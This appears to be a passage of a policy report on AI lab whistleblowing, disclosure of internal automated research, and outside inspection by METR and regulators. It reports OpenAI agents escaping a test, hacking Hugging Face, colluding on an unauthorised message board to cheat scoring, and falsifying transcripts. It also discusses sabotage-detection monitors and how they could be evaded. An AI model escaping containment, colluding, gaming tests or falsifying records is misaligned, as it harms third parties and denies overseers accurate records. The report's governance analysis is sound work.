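| Anthropic | Policy on one subject | Breaches of its scaling policy; employees, directors and apparently some research partners | The officer in charge of that policy | Yes | Promised in 2024 for reports about that officer |
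| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's code of conduct | Alphabet's employees | No AI safety policy published | No AI safety policy published | No AI safety policy published |
| Meta | Code of conduct that refers to a whistleblowing policy | Meta's employees | A reporting line; full policy not published | Full policy not published | Full policy not published |
| xAI | Nothing | xAI's employees, by its own account | Not published | Not published | Not published |

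A company with blanks may still have such protection. xAI might have an excellent private policy, but a job applicant or an outside expert couldn't tell. xAI also skipped the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, the first time it had missed one, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's published policy would cover the December plan only if the plan broke the company's scaling policy. AIWI explains that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not yet published. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency response system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but neither is designed for a complaint about the chief executive.

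OpenAI's policy is broader, covering any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, including risks from new capabilities. The previous version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), directed concerns about the research roadmap to the teams in charge of it. AIWI considers that the revision fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

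But the new policy treats misconduct and AI safety differently. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, investigate, and normally give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but it does not consider this a formal investigation. If Larkfield had this policy and an engineer reported the December plan, Compliance could close the matter after finding that the chief executive and the head of research were the right people and knew the facts, and the engineer would hear only that the review had ended.

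AIWI also notes that the policy does not explicitly commit the company to SB 53's monthly updates, its quarterly briefings or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but an employee deciding whether to report can't count on them. Protection after a report is weak across the industry. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), all eight companies scored zero on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Only three scored any points for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block reports about safety.

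### When the complaint is about the leaders

An internal channel works best when executives don't know about a problem and would want to fix it, such as when a manager fakes a safety test. If an employee is worried about a decision the chief executive made, the chief executive may learn only that someone objects.

The people who handle the report also answer to superiors in the company. At OpenAI, the Compliance team manages the anonymous line and chooses what to escalate. AIWI found it unclear how independent the team is of Legal, HR and the executives. Company lawyers have a similar conflict because they must act in the company's interest, not the employee's. SB 53 keeps an accused officer out of the quarterly briefing only if the report alleges wrongdoing, so a report that describes the December plan as lawful but reckless might go directly to the person who devised it.

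Anonymity also protects a whistleblower less when fewer people know the secret. Larkfield's leaders could struggle to identify one engineer among forty, but if only four people knew, the details of the report might reveal who wrote it. OpenAI says it cannot access data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but that doesn't prevent this kind of guesswork. Anthropic's safety policy, as Zinner describes it, includes plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behavior by insiders. This monitoring could catch a thief or a misbehaving agent, but it might also discourage an employee from opening the documents needed to support a complaint.

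AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because if 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about 95% of the cases even if reporting externally were equally risky. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first is still sound, partly because some federal protections don't cover people who report only internally.

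A direct line to independent directors would avoid several of these problems. The OpenAI employee who stopped a director in the hallway reached one by chance, but AIWI found no formal route to the board in the 2026 policy for employees who disagree with how Compliance handled their concern. Employees can go to a government authority at any time without telling the company, but OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct.

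## What should a useful disclosure contain?

A useful disclosure would let outsiders work out how much AI systems do inside a company, how closely people check that work, and what the company is about to change. The reports that governments require can leave out most of this. Charnock and colleagues have proposed a detailed list of what companies should reveal about the AI they already use, but a disclosure about a plan like Larkfield's would need to cover more.

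### What AI is doing now

The list covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, because a model that edits training code can do the same damage whether or not customers can also use it. Charnock and colleagues use a separate term, "unreleased models", for systems that only the developer can use. Outsiders may find it especially hard to judge what a thief could do with one of these.

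Charnock and colleagues list four categories of information. Under capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and how far ahead they are in areas such as cyberattacks. If an internal model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, outsiders can make a good guess at its safety training. But these disclosures might alert rivals to a new training run long before release, so the researchers suggest telling regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay. They also want companies to report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of engineering and research skill, although the best models may be close to the maximum score on both.

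The usage category would reveal most about a plan like Larkfield's. It covers what jobs models do, whether they typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to the training pipeline are reviewed by a human expert. The pipeline is the code and data that produce the next model. An agent that runs for days can do more harm before anyone notices, and an unreviewed change can carry a fault into the next model. Publishing the details could expose trade secrets and attract criticism, so the public would get only a broad summary. Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator may still dislike what it reads, but argue that companies benefit from finding problems early. That is probably true for the company as a whole, but the argument may not persuade the executive who approved the practice.

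For safety mitigations, the company would list its safeguards, describe its attempts to defeat them and give its models' scores on tests for misalignment. The attempts are the most informative part, because even a long list of monitors gives little protection if they are easy to fool. But a thief or a misaligned model could use the same information to get past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch bad behavior. They consider alignment practices mostly safe to publish, but would share the details of safeguards only with trusted readers through secure channels.

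The governance part of a disclosure covers the uses a company prohibits, who has access to its internal models, what worrying behavior it monitors for and how it would respond. A ban on models modifying their own weights, for example, suggests the company has considered that danger. The number and seniority of people with access indicate how concentrated control is. Publishing this information could lead companies to stop looking for faults they would have to reveal, though confidential outside reviews could reduce that risk. Companies could also use a rival's weaker rules to excuse their own, which confidentiality does little to prevent.

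Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four items that they think are valuable and cheap to report:

- the worrying behaviors a company monitors, and its planned responses
- how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how

This shortlist omits how long agents run unsteered, one of the things Larkfield's plan would change most. Charnock and colleagues prefer a standalone report to a section in each model's release documents, because some internal work isn't tied to any one model. They want a new report after every significant change in use, and at least every 90 days.

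### Measuring the shift to AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research and whether people can still oversee it. They are mainly concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check.

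At Larkfield, the AI permission list would probably give the earliest warning. It records what agents may do, such as starting a training run, and what human approval they need. The list would have to change by the day the plan took effect, while most other measures would change afterwards. But practice can be looser than the list, for example if staff approve every request without reading it.

Automating research would also raise a company's capital share, the percentage of its research spending that goes on computing. If Larkfield spends $6 billion of an $8 billion research budget on computing, its capital share is 75%. Another $4 billion of computing would raise it to 83% (10 ÷ 12). The extra money might pay for research agents or for one large training run, so Chan and colleagues would also track how the company divides its computing power. If it used more of that power to run models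 internally, relative to serving customers, that would suggest automation. They rate these computing figures as highly sensitive and suggest that governments could collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

Staff numbers are harder to interpret. A fall could mean that AI is replacing researchers and that fewer people are left to check its work. But AI can make human researchers more valuable until it can do the last few tasks that need them, so a company close to full automation might still be hiring. Chan and colleagues also propose surveying staff whenever the company makes a major decision, such as launching a training run. The survey would ask whether AI suggested the options and whether people adopted its recommendation with little change.

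Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures lag behind events. Automating the last human task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that it is unclear what value of any measure should count as too risky, and that none of the measures tests whether staff understand the research. An engineer could review every change and still no longer understand how the system works.

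### What a plan needs in addition

Almost everything on these lists describes current use, the main exception being how a company plans to respond to worrying behavior. Neither group of researchers says what a company should disclose about a plan to automate more research, but their work and other sources suggest four additions. The basic idea for each addition comes from a source, but applying it to plans is an inference.

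The disclosure should state what the company plans to let AI agents do autonomously, for how long and from what date. Chan and colleagues' permission lists and Charnock and colleagues' question about work done without human steering already cover current autonomy, so adding a second column for planned autonomy would be enough.

It should also state the conditions for going ahead with the plan. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test systems before using them internally and commit to safeguards that depend on the results. Some companies' safety frameworks include such thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, for instance, is a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with a 2024 baseline. But that threshold depends on what a model can do, so Larkfield could give the same model much more freedom without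 crossing it. Its plan therefore needs a condition tied to the new permissions.

Someone has to judge whether the company has met the condition. Stix and colleagues want companies to explain how they supervise and enforce their internal rules. Anthropic thinks an agreed pause in AI development must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and the same questions apply to a decision to proceed. If Larkfield doesn't name a judge, the executives who want the plan will probably decide whether it is safe.

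Finally, a useful disclosure should include notice of changes. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that companies should report again whenever something undermines their previous argument that internal use is safe. When a plan changes, the notice has to come before the change, early enough for someone to object. How early is a matter of judgement, and an exception for emergencies seems sensible.

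### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield decides to disclose its plan on 1 September. Under the plan, its agents will choose and launch most training experiments from 1 December and run them for up to three days without human steering. The company writes three versions of the disclosure. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Public | Regulator | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without human steering | Hours now; up to three days from December | 6 hours now; 72 hours from 1 December | Length of every agent run since June |
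| Launches without human approval | A minority now; most from December | 20 of 200 experiments a week now; 140 of 200 planned | Permission list for each team, and launch records |
| Computing power for agents | A limited share of research computing | 4% now; up to 15% planned | Weekly use by type of work |
| Human review of training changes | Most now; a minority from December | 60% now; 20% planned | 500 changes of the evaluator's choice, with any later defects |
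| Tests of the monitors | They catch more than four in five planted sabotage attempts | They caught 172 of 200 (86%) | The 28 misses, and access to repeat the test |
| Condition for going ahead | Monitors must pass a tougher test | At least 95% of 400 planted attempts caught | Test design, and the right to add attempts |
| Who decides | Chief executive and independent directors | Names of the four people who must all agree | Decision memo, without the names of staff who objected |
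| Notice of changes | A report every 90 days | 30 days before raising any limit; 2 days after an emergency change | New permission list on the day it changes |

The regulator would learn three months ahead that Larkfield's monitors do not meet the company's own condition. Larkfield would then have to improve them, delay the plan or explain why it had relaxed the condition. Without the disclosure, outsiders would not have known that the condition existed.

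The regulator could also estimate how many sabotage attempts the monitors would miss. At 140 a week, agents would launch about 7,300 experiments a year without approval. If agents tried to sabotage one in 1,000, there would be about seven attempts a year. Monitors that catch 86% of attempts would miss about one a year, and monitors that catch 95% would miss about one every three years. The sabotage rate is a guess. Chan and colleagues also caution that AI systems told to misbehave in a test may act differently from systems that do so unprompted. That is a good reason to let the evaluator see the 28 misses and try other attacks.

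The public version contains little that would help an attacker. Chan and colleagues consider overall detection rates less sensitive than a breakdown by type of attack. If Larkfield worried that rivals would race to beat its December date, it could leave the date out of the public version until the plan took effect but still give it to the regulator.

Larkfield could also fill in the table dishonestly. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can be used against them later. This seems optimistic, because a false report is only dangerous to a company if someone finds out the truth, and of these three readers, only the evaluator could check it.

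### What the companies published in 2026

Three companies answered some of these questions with figures published in 2026. Anthropic released *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September, and Google DeepMind reported on its own research in Google's October safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives Google DeepMind's figures on code and human steering.

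| Item | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, September | Google DeepMind's October figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs AI does | Writing and reviewing code, running experiments | Agent output across six kinds of research work | Most production code |
| Time without human steering | "Hours of work", with no breakdown | How often people intervened, by length of task | Not covered |
| Human review of changes | AI reviews proposed changes; human share not given | Not given | People steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |
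| Split of computing power | Not given | Weekly shifts within one kind of training | Not covered |
| Tests of safeguards | Share of past bugs an AI reviewer would have caught | New restrictions, but no detection rates | Not covered |
| Planned autonomy | Possible futures, without dates | Automated researcher under human supervision by March 2028 | Not covered |
| Condition for going ahead | Would expect to slow or pause if rivals verifiably did | Would slow or stop if it could not adequately safeguard a system | Not covered |
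| Who decides, and notice of changes | Not given | "People" decide; more updates promised, without a schedule | Not covered |

Anthropic's strongest evidence is about what its AI can do. In one test, Anthropic had its models propose a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path. Another model rated the best model's choice as better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. When the researcher had already chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results help outsiders judge how close AI is to choosing experiments by itself, which is what Larkfield wants its agents to do.

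The article contains much less about how Anthropic checks the work. It describes human code review as a new bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. A company under pressure to move faster might be tempted to remove human review at this point, so the share of changes that people still review would have been one of the most useful numbers to include. Anthropic is careful about the figures it does give. For instance, it thinks the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

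OpenAI published more about daily operations, in an account that Fortune (2026) described as unusually granular. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had done less work than humans. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output, which supports OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities.

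OpenAI may also have revealed more than it intended about how it divides its computing power. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI gave no absolute amounts, but these percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in that analysis. If their earlier share was s, then 0.85 × 0.592 × s = 0.172 × (1 − s), which gives s ≈ 0.25. A competitor could do the same calculation, so companies have some reason to worry about publishing even percentages.

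Of the three, OpenAI disclosed the most about its plans: a goal, a date and a commitment to human supervision. It didn't define the level of risk that would make it stop, or name who would decide. But it had shown it was willing to stop when, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Google DeepMind's figure of 88% comes closest to the share of work that people check, but it measures how much they steer. Someone who gives an agent a task has steered the change, even if nobody reads the resulting code. The company also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Yet *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in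 the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

Both statements could be true. If research is getting harder, AI might contribute a great deal yet only keep progress at its usual rate. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than his colleagues were in a safety report. If Google DeepMind had published the share of computing power under agents' control in both October and November, outsiders could better judge which explanation is right.

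## Can outsiders inspect what a company does not disclose?

Outsiders can inspect a company's internal records if the company agrees or the law requires it to give access. A company that agrees negotiates the scope with the inspectors and usually keeps a right to remove confidential details from what they publish. If it refuses a request, the inspectors can complain or leave, but they can't make it hand anything over. When the law requires access, an authority decides what to ask for, and a company that refuses can face a court order or a fine. The public may still learn less than it would from a voluntary inspection, because authorities generally keep what they collect confidential unless they bring a case.

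### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know at the time, according to Fortune (2026). The company later asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to analyse part of the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August, and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

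OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated the hack and planned to prevent another.

Within those dates, the researchers got more access as they raised concerns. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back after they questioned, in their first private report, how it had put the data together. In their second report they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and gave them more data. By the end they had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

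The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible, and they seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work but joined anyway.

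Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated. This is a problem for any inspection of what agents did, because inspectors have to rely largely on records that the agents may have altered.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their work. Reading 1,300 transcripts during their six days on site would have required each of three people to finish about 72 very long documents a day. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity of the agents they were studying. They could not confirm the claims in OpenAI's report because they did not see it before it came out.

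OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The researchers' private report contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, beyond what they noted in the text.

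They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. But any inspector who depends on an invitation has a reason to be polite, and most readers can't tell how much information they lose as a result.

According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation of this kind would need the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI's staff answered questions and shared over a thousand transcripts, but the earlier incidents in training were out of scope. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did in those few days much better than they could explain where the behavior came from.

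### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list of what it reviewed, which includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

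METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore analysed scores that Anthropic had measured.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. A figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

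Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees gained access.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. Based on the test scores alone, Anthropic might have barely accelerated or nearly tripled its pace.

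*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also had to work out the cause of the acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, a simple split of the increase would put Anthropic at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's extra help.

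Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what had caused the company's acceleration. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An engineer who works 12 times faster may still wait just as long for training runs, or may run experiments that turn out not to be worth doing.

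METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back progress. It also learned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

These findings cover how fast research is going and why, not what the company intends to do. An evaluator who asked METR's questions at Larkfield might measure the acceleration accurately and never learn of the plan for people to stop approving experiments in December. If the plan came up in an interview, Larkfield could remove it from the public report.

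### What the August risk report left out

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa recounts that in this version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

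The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic was well below 2, when the company privately thought it might be above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It disagreed about the early warning threshold for automated research, which it thought those models had plausibly crossed. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the acceleration threshold in its safety policy.

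METR (2026) had already criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing. Two unfavourable reviews in six months are decent evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. Only someone who had read both versions of the August report could have found the difference between them. The public learned of it more than two months later, because Anthropic had let METR read both and publish the comparison.

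### What readers can check after redaction

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

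| METR's conclusion | What readers can still check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores rose about 1.9 times as fast | The method, and how far the result moves under other assumptions | The scores of models they can't run |
| Capabilities are improving about twice as fast | Whether 2 falls within the range the test scores allow | Redacted evidence that led METR towards 2 |
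| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | That METR called this an uncertain guess | Part of the evidence for weighing AI against other causes |
| No shortage is holding progress back | Whether later models keep improving as quickly | The analysis of possible shortages |
| The August report understated the acceleration | The public wording, and METR's figure of 1.97 | The rest of the private version |

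Readers can still draw conclusions from the redacted assessment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted text. After comparing the public version with Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra concluded on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its acceleration threshold. The company announced this four days later. But Cotra knows the people who wrote the assessment and has good reason to trust their judgement. Someone who doesn't trust METR has only an estimate from test scores, which could be as low as 1.1.

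The redacted evidence may not be more alarming than the published evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about how to put it together. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish, and he may be right.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious. If the evidence revealed how to make AI research faster, publishing it could speed up the race that worries people, so those who want AI development to slow down have more cause than most to want it kept private.

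A company could give the same explanation for withholding a fact that was merely embarrassing. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Investors accept an accountant's opinion without reading every invoice because accountants follow established standards and investors know roughly what a clean opinion means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Other experts therefore need to see the evidence to develop those standards.

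That seems right for evidence about how evaluators measure risk, but less so for a training technique that a rival could copy. As a compromise, redactions could expire, since a detail that would help competitors in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. Alternatively, a second evaluator with no ties to METR could read the full text and publish whether it reached the same conclusion, though this would create another copy that could be stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

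### Could a regulator read the full text?

Government investigators with a reason to ask could probably obtain the text that Anthropic redacts. Anthropic's redaction rights limit what METR can publish, but a private agreement doesn't normally let anyone ignore a valid subpoena. To protect trade secrets, courts usually restrict who sees a document and rarely keep it from investigators altogether. Anthropic could also show the text to officials voluntarily.

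No American law routinely requires companies to let outsiders inspect what they don't disclose. California's SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted copies of the documents it makes them publish, but METR's assessment isn't one of them. To see the undisclosed text, the state's attorney general would need to be conducting an investigation to which it was relevant.

An investigator could examine whether the August report broke SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On the public evidence, the case would be weak. Anthropic's central estimate really was below 2, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, and the law excuses good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. The investigator might still want to read the private version before deciding.

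Congress has broader powers. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see the whole assessment along with whatever else the company knows. A committee can investigate to decide whether a new law is needed, without accusing anyone of breaking an existing one. But committees can publish what they obtain, so Anthropic would have more reason to resist than if a regulator had promised confidentiality.

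### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

On 12 September 2026, in an essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also expand access for outside evaluators, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

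Anthropic began to act within about five weeks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had started work on these terms. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

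Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the evaluators have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Сизов adds that Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

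As written, the new terms are a large improvement on those of the November assessment. METR began that work in August, so it presumably used an earlier agreement. If the new categories are as narrow as the examples suggest, Anthropic could no longer remove something only because it might help a rival go faster, although it might still be able to remove some of the same information as details of model architecture. METR's next major assessment of Anthropic will be the first good test of the new terms.

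OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had allowed only six days for the Hugging Face investigation, but the longer access was still temporary. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation. It has also dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, who disputes its reasons.

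*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written in September before Anthropic announced its terms, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

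The staffing problem is the easiest to fix, and METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. The complaint that METR is too close to AI companies has some merit, but its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are not what one would expect from an evaluator beholden to the company.

The main weakness of Anthropic's arrangement with METR is that METR has no authority over the company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't dismiss those examiners if it dislikes their findings, because they work for a regulator that can punish it. Anthropic could end METR's access with some damage to its reputation, and it would be most tempted to do so when METR had found something serious. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter alongside access, according to Irene Solaiman, Hugging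 Face's policy chief, as reported by EconoTimes.

### What authorities can compel

The July hack and similar incidents have also led to official investigations. Authorities in California, Washington and Brussels can demand companies' private records, and Illinois will add regular audits.

| Who inspects | What they can ask for | What may become public | If the company refuses | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
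| California's attorney general | Documents and testimony relevant to an investigation | Evidence used in court; officials generally keep other business secrets private | The attorney general can ask a state court to enforce the subpoena | Subpoenaed OpenAI around 1 October 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony about possible unfair or deceptive practices | Complaints and settlements; public records requests don't reach the evidence | The commission can ask a federal court to enforce its demand | Opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI around 30 September 2026 |
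| European Commission | Information and access to models, to check compliance with the AI Act | Decisions, without trade secrets | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Reportedly preparing formal investigations in early December 2026 |
| Independent auditors in Illinois | Unredacted documents and other material they reasonably need | The audit report, with redactions | The company would break state law | Audits start in 2028 |

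California's subpoena is part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, according to Nolan. That inquiry and the Federal Trade Commission's could both lead to automated research, although neither is specifically about it. An investigator who asks why nobody stopped a group of agents will also want to know who was responsible for monitoring them.

These powers are better suited to discovering a plan than METR's access is. An investigator can demand emails and memos in which executives discussed what to do next, and can question them under oath about discussions held only in person. Larkfield's March conversation left no document, but the company's chief executive would have to describe it truthfully if asked, or risk a perjury charge.

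An investigator still needs to know what to ask. The American inquiries followed incidents that were already public, and Larkfield's plan has not harmed anyone. The Federal Trade Commission must also tie its questions to possibly unfair or deceptive conduct, which would be difficult if Larkfield had said nothing about who approves its experiments.

The European Commission can inquire more directly into how models are developed. Under the AI Act, it can require documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request technical access, including to source code. It can fine a company that supplies misleading information or blocks an evaluation, even if the model itself complies with the Act. The Next Web reported in October 2026, citing Euronews, that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg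 report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The companies may argue that the Act exempts internal research, which is still an open question.

Illinois will require audits whether or not there has been a scandal. The law sets what the audits must cover, but companies will presumably choose and pay their auditors, as they do for financial audits. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to soften criticism, much as an evaluator who wants to be invited back does.

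An outside assessment looks affordable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 2.5 people 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. Finding enough qualified people who have no ties to the companies may be harder. An auditor who starts in 2028 will also be too late to inspect a plan like Larkfield's before it takes effect.

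## When does the law protect an employee who reveals a plan?

The law usually protects an employee who reveals a plan only if the plan breaks a law and the employee reports it inside the company or to a government authority. When a plan is dangerous but lawful, protection depends heavily on where the employee works. New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom protect people who report some lawful dangers, but California does so only for a small group of AI employees. Few laws protect someone who takes a confidential plan straight to a journalist.

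### The four tests

Most whistleblower laws test four things:

- the speaker, usually an employee and sometimes a contractor or former employee
- the subject, most often a violation of the law
- the recipient, usually someone with authority inside the company or a government body
- the speaker's belief, which normally has to be reasonable but doesn't have to turn out to be correct

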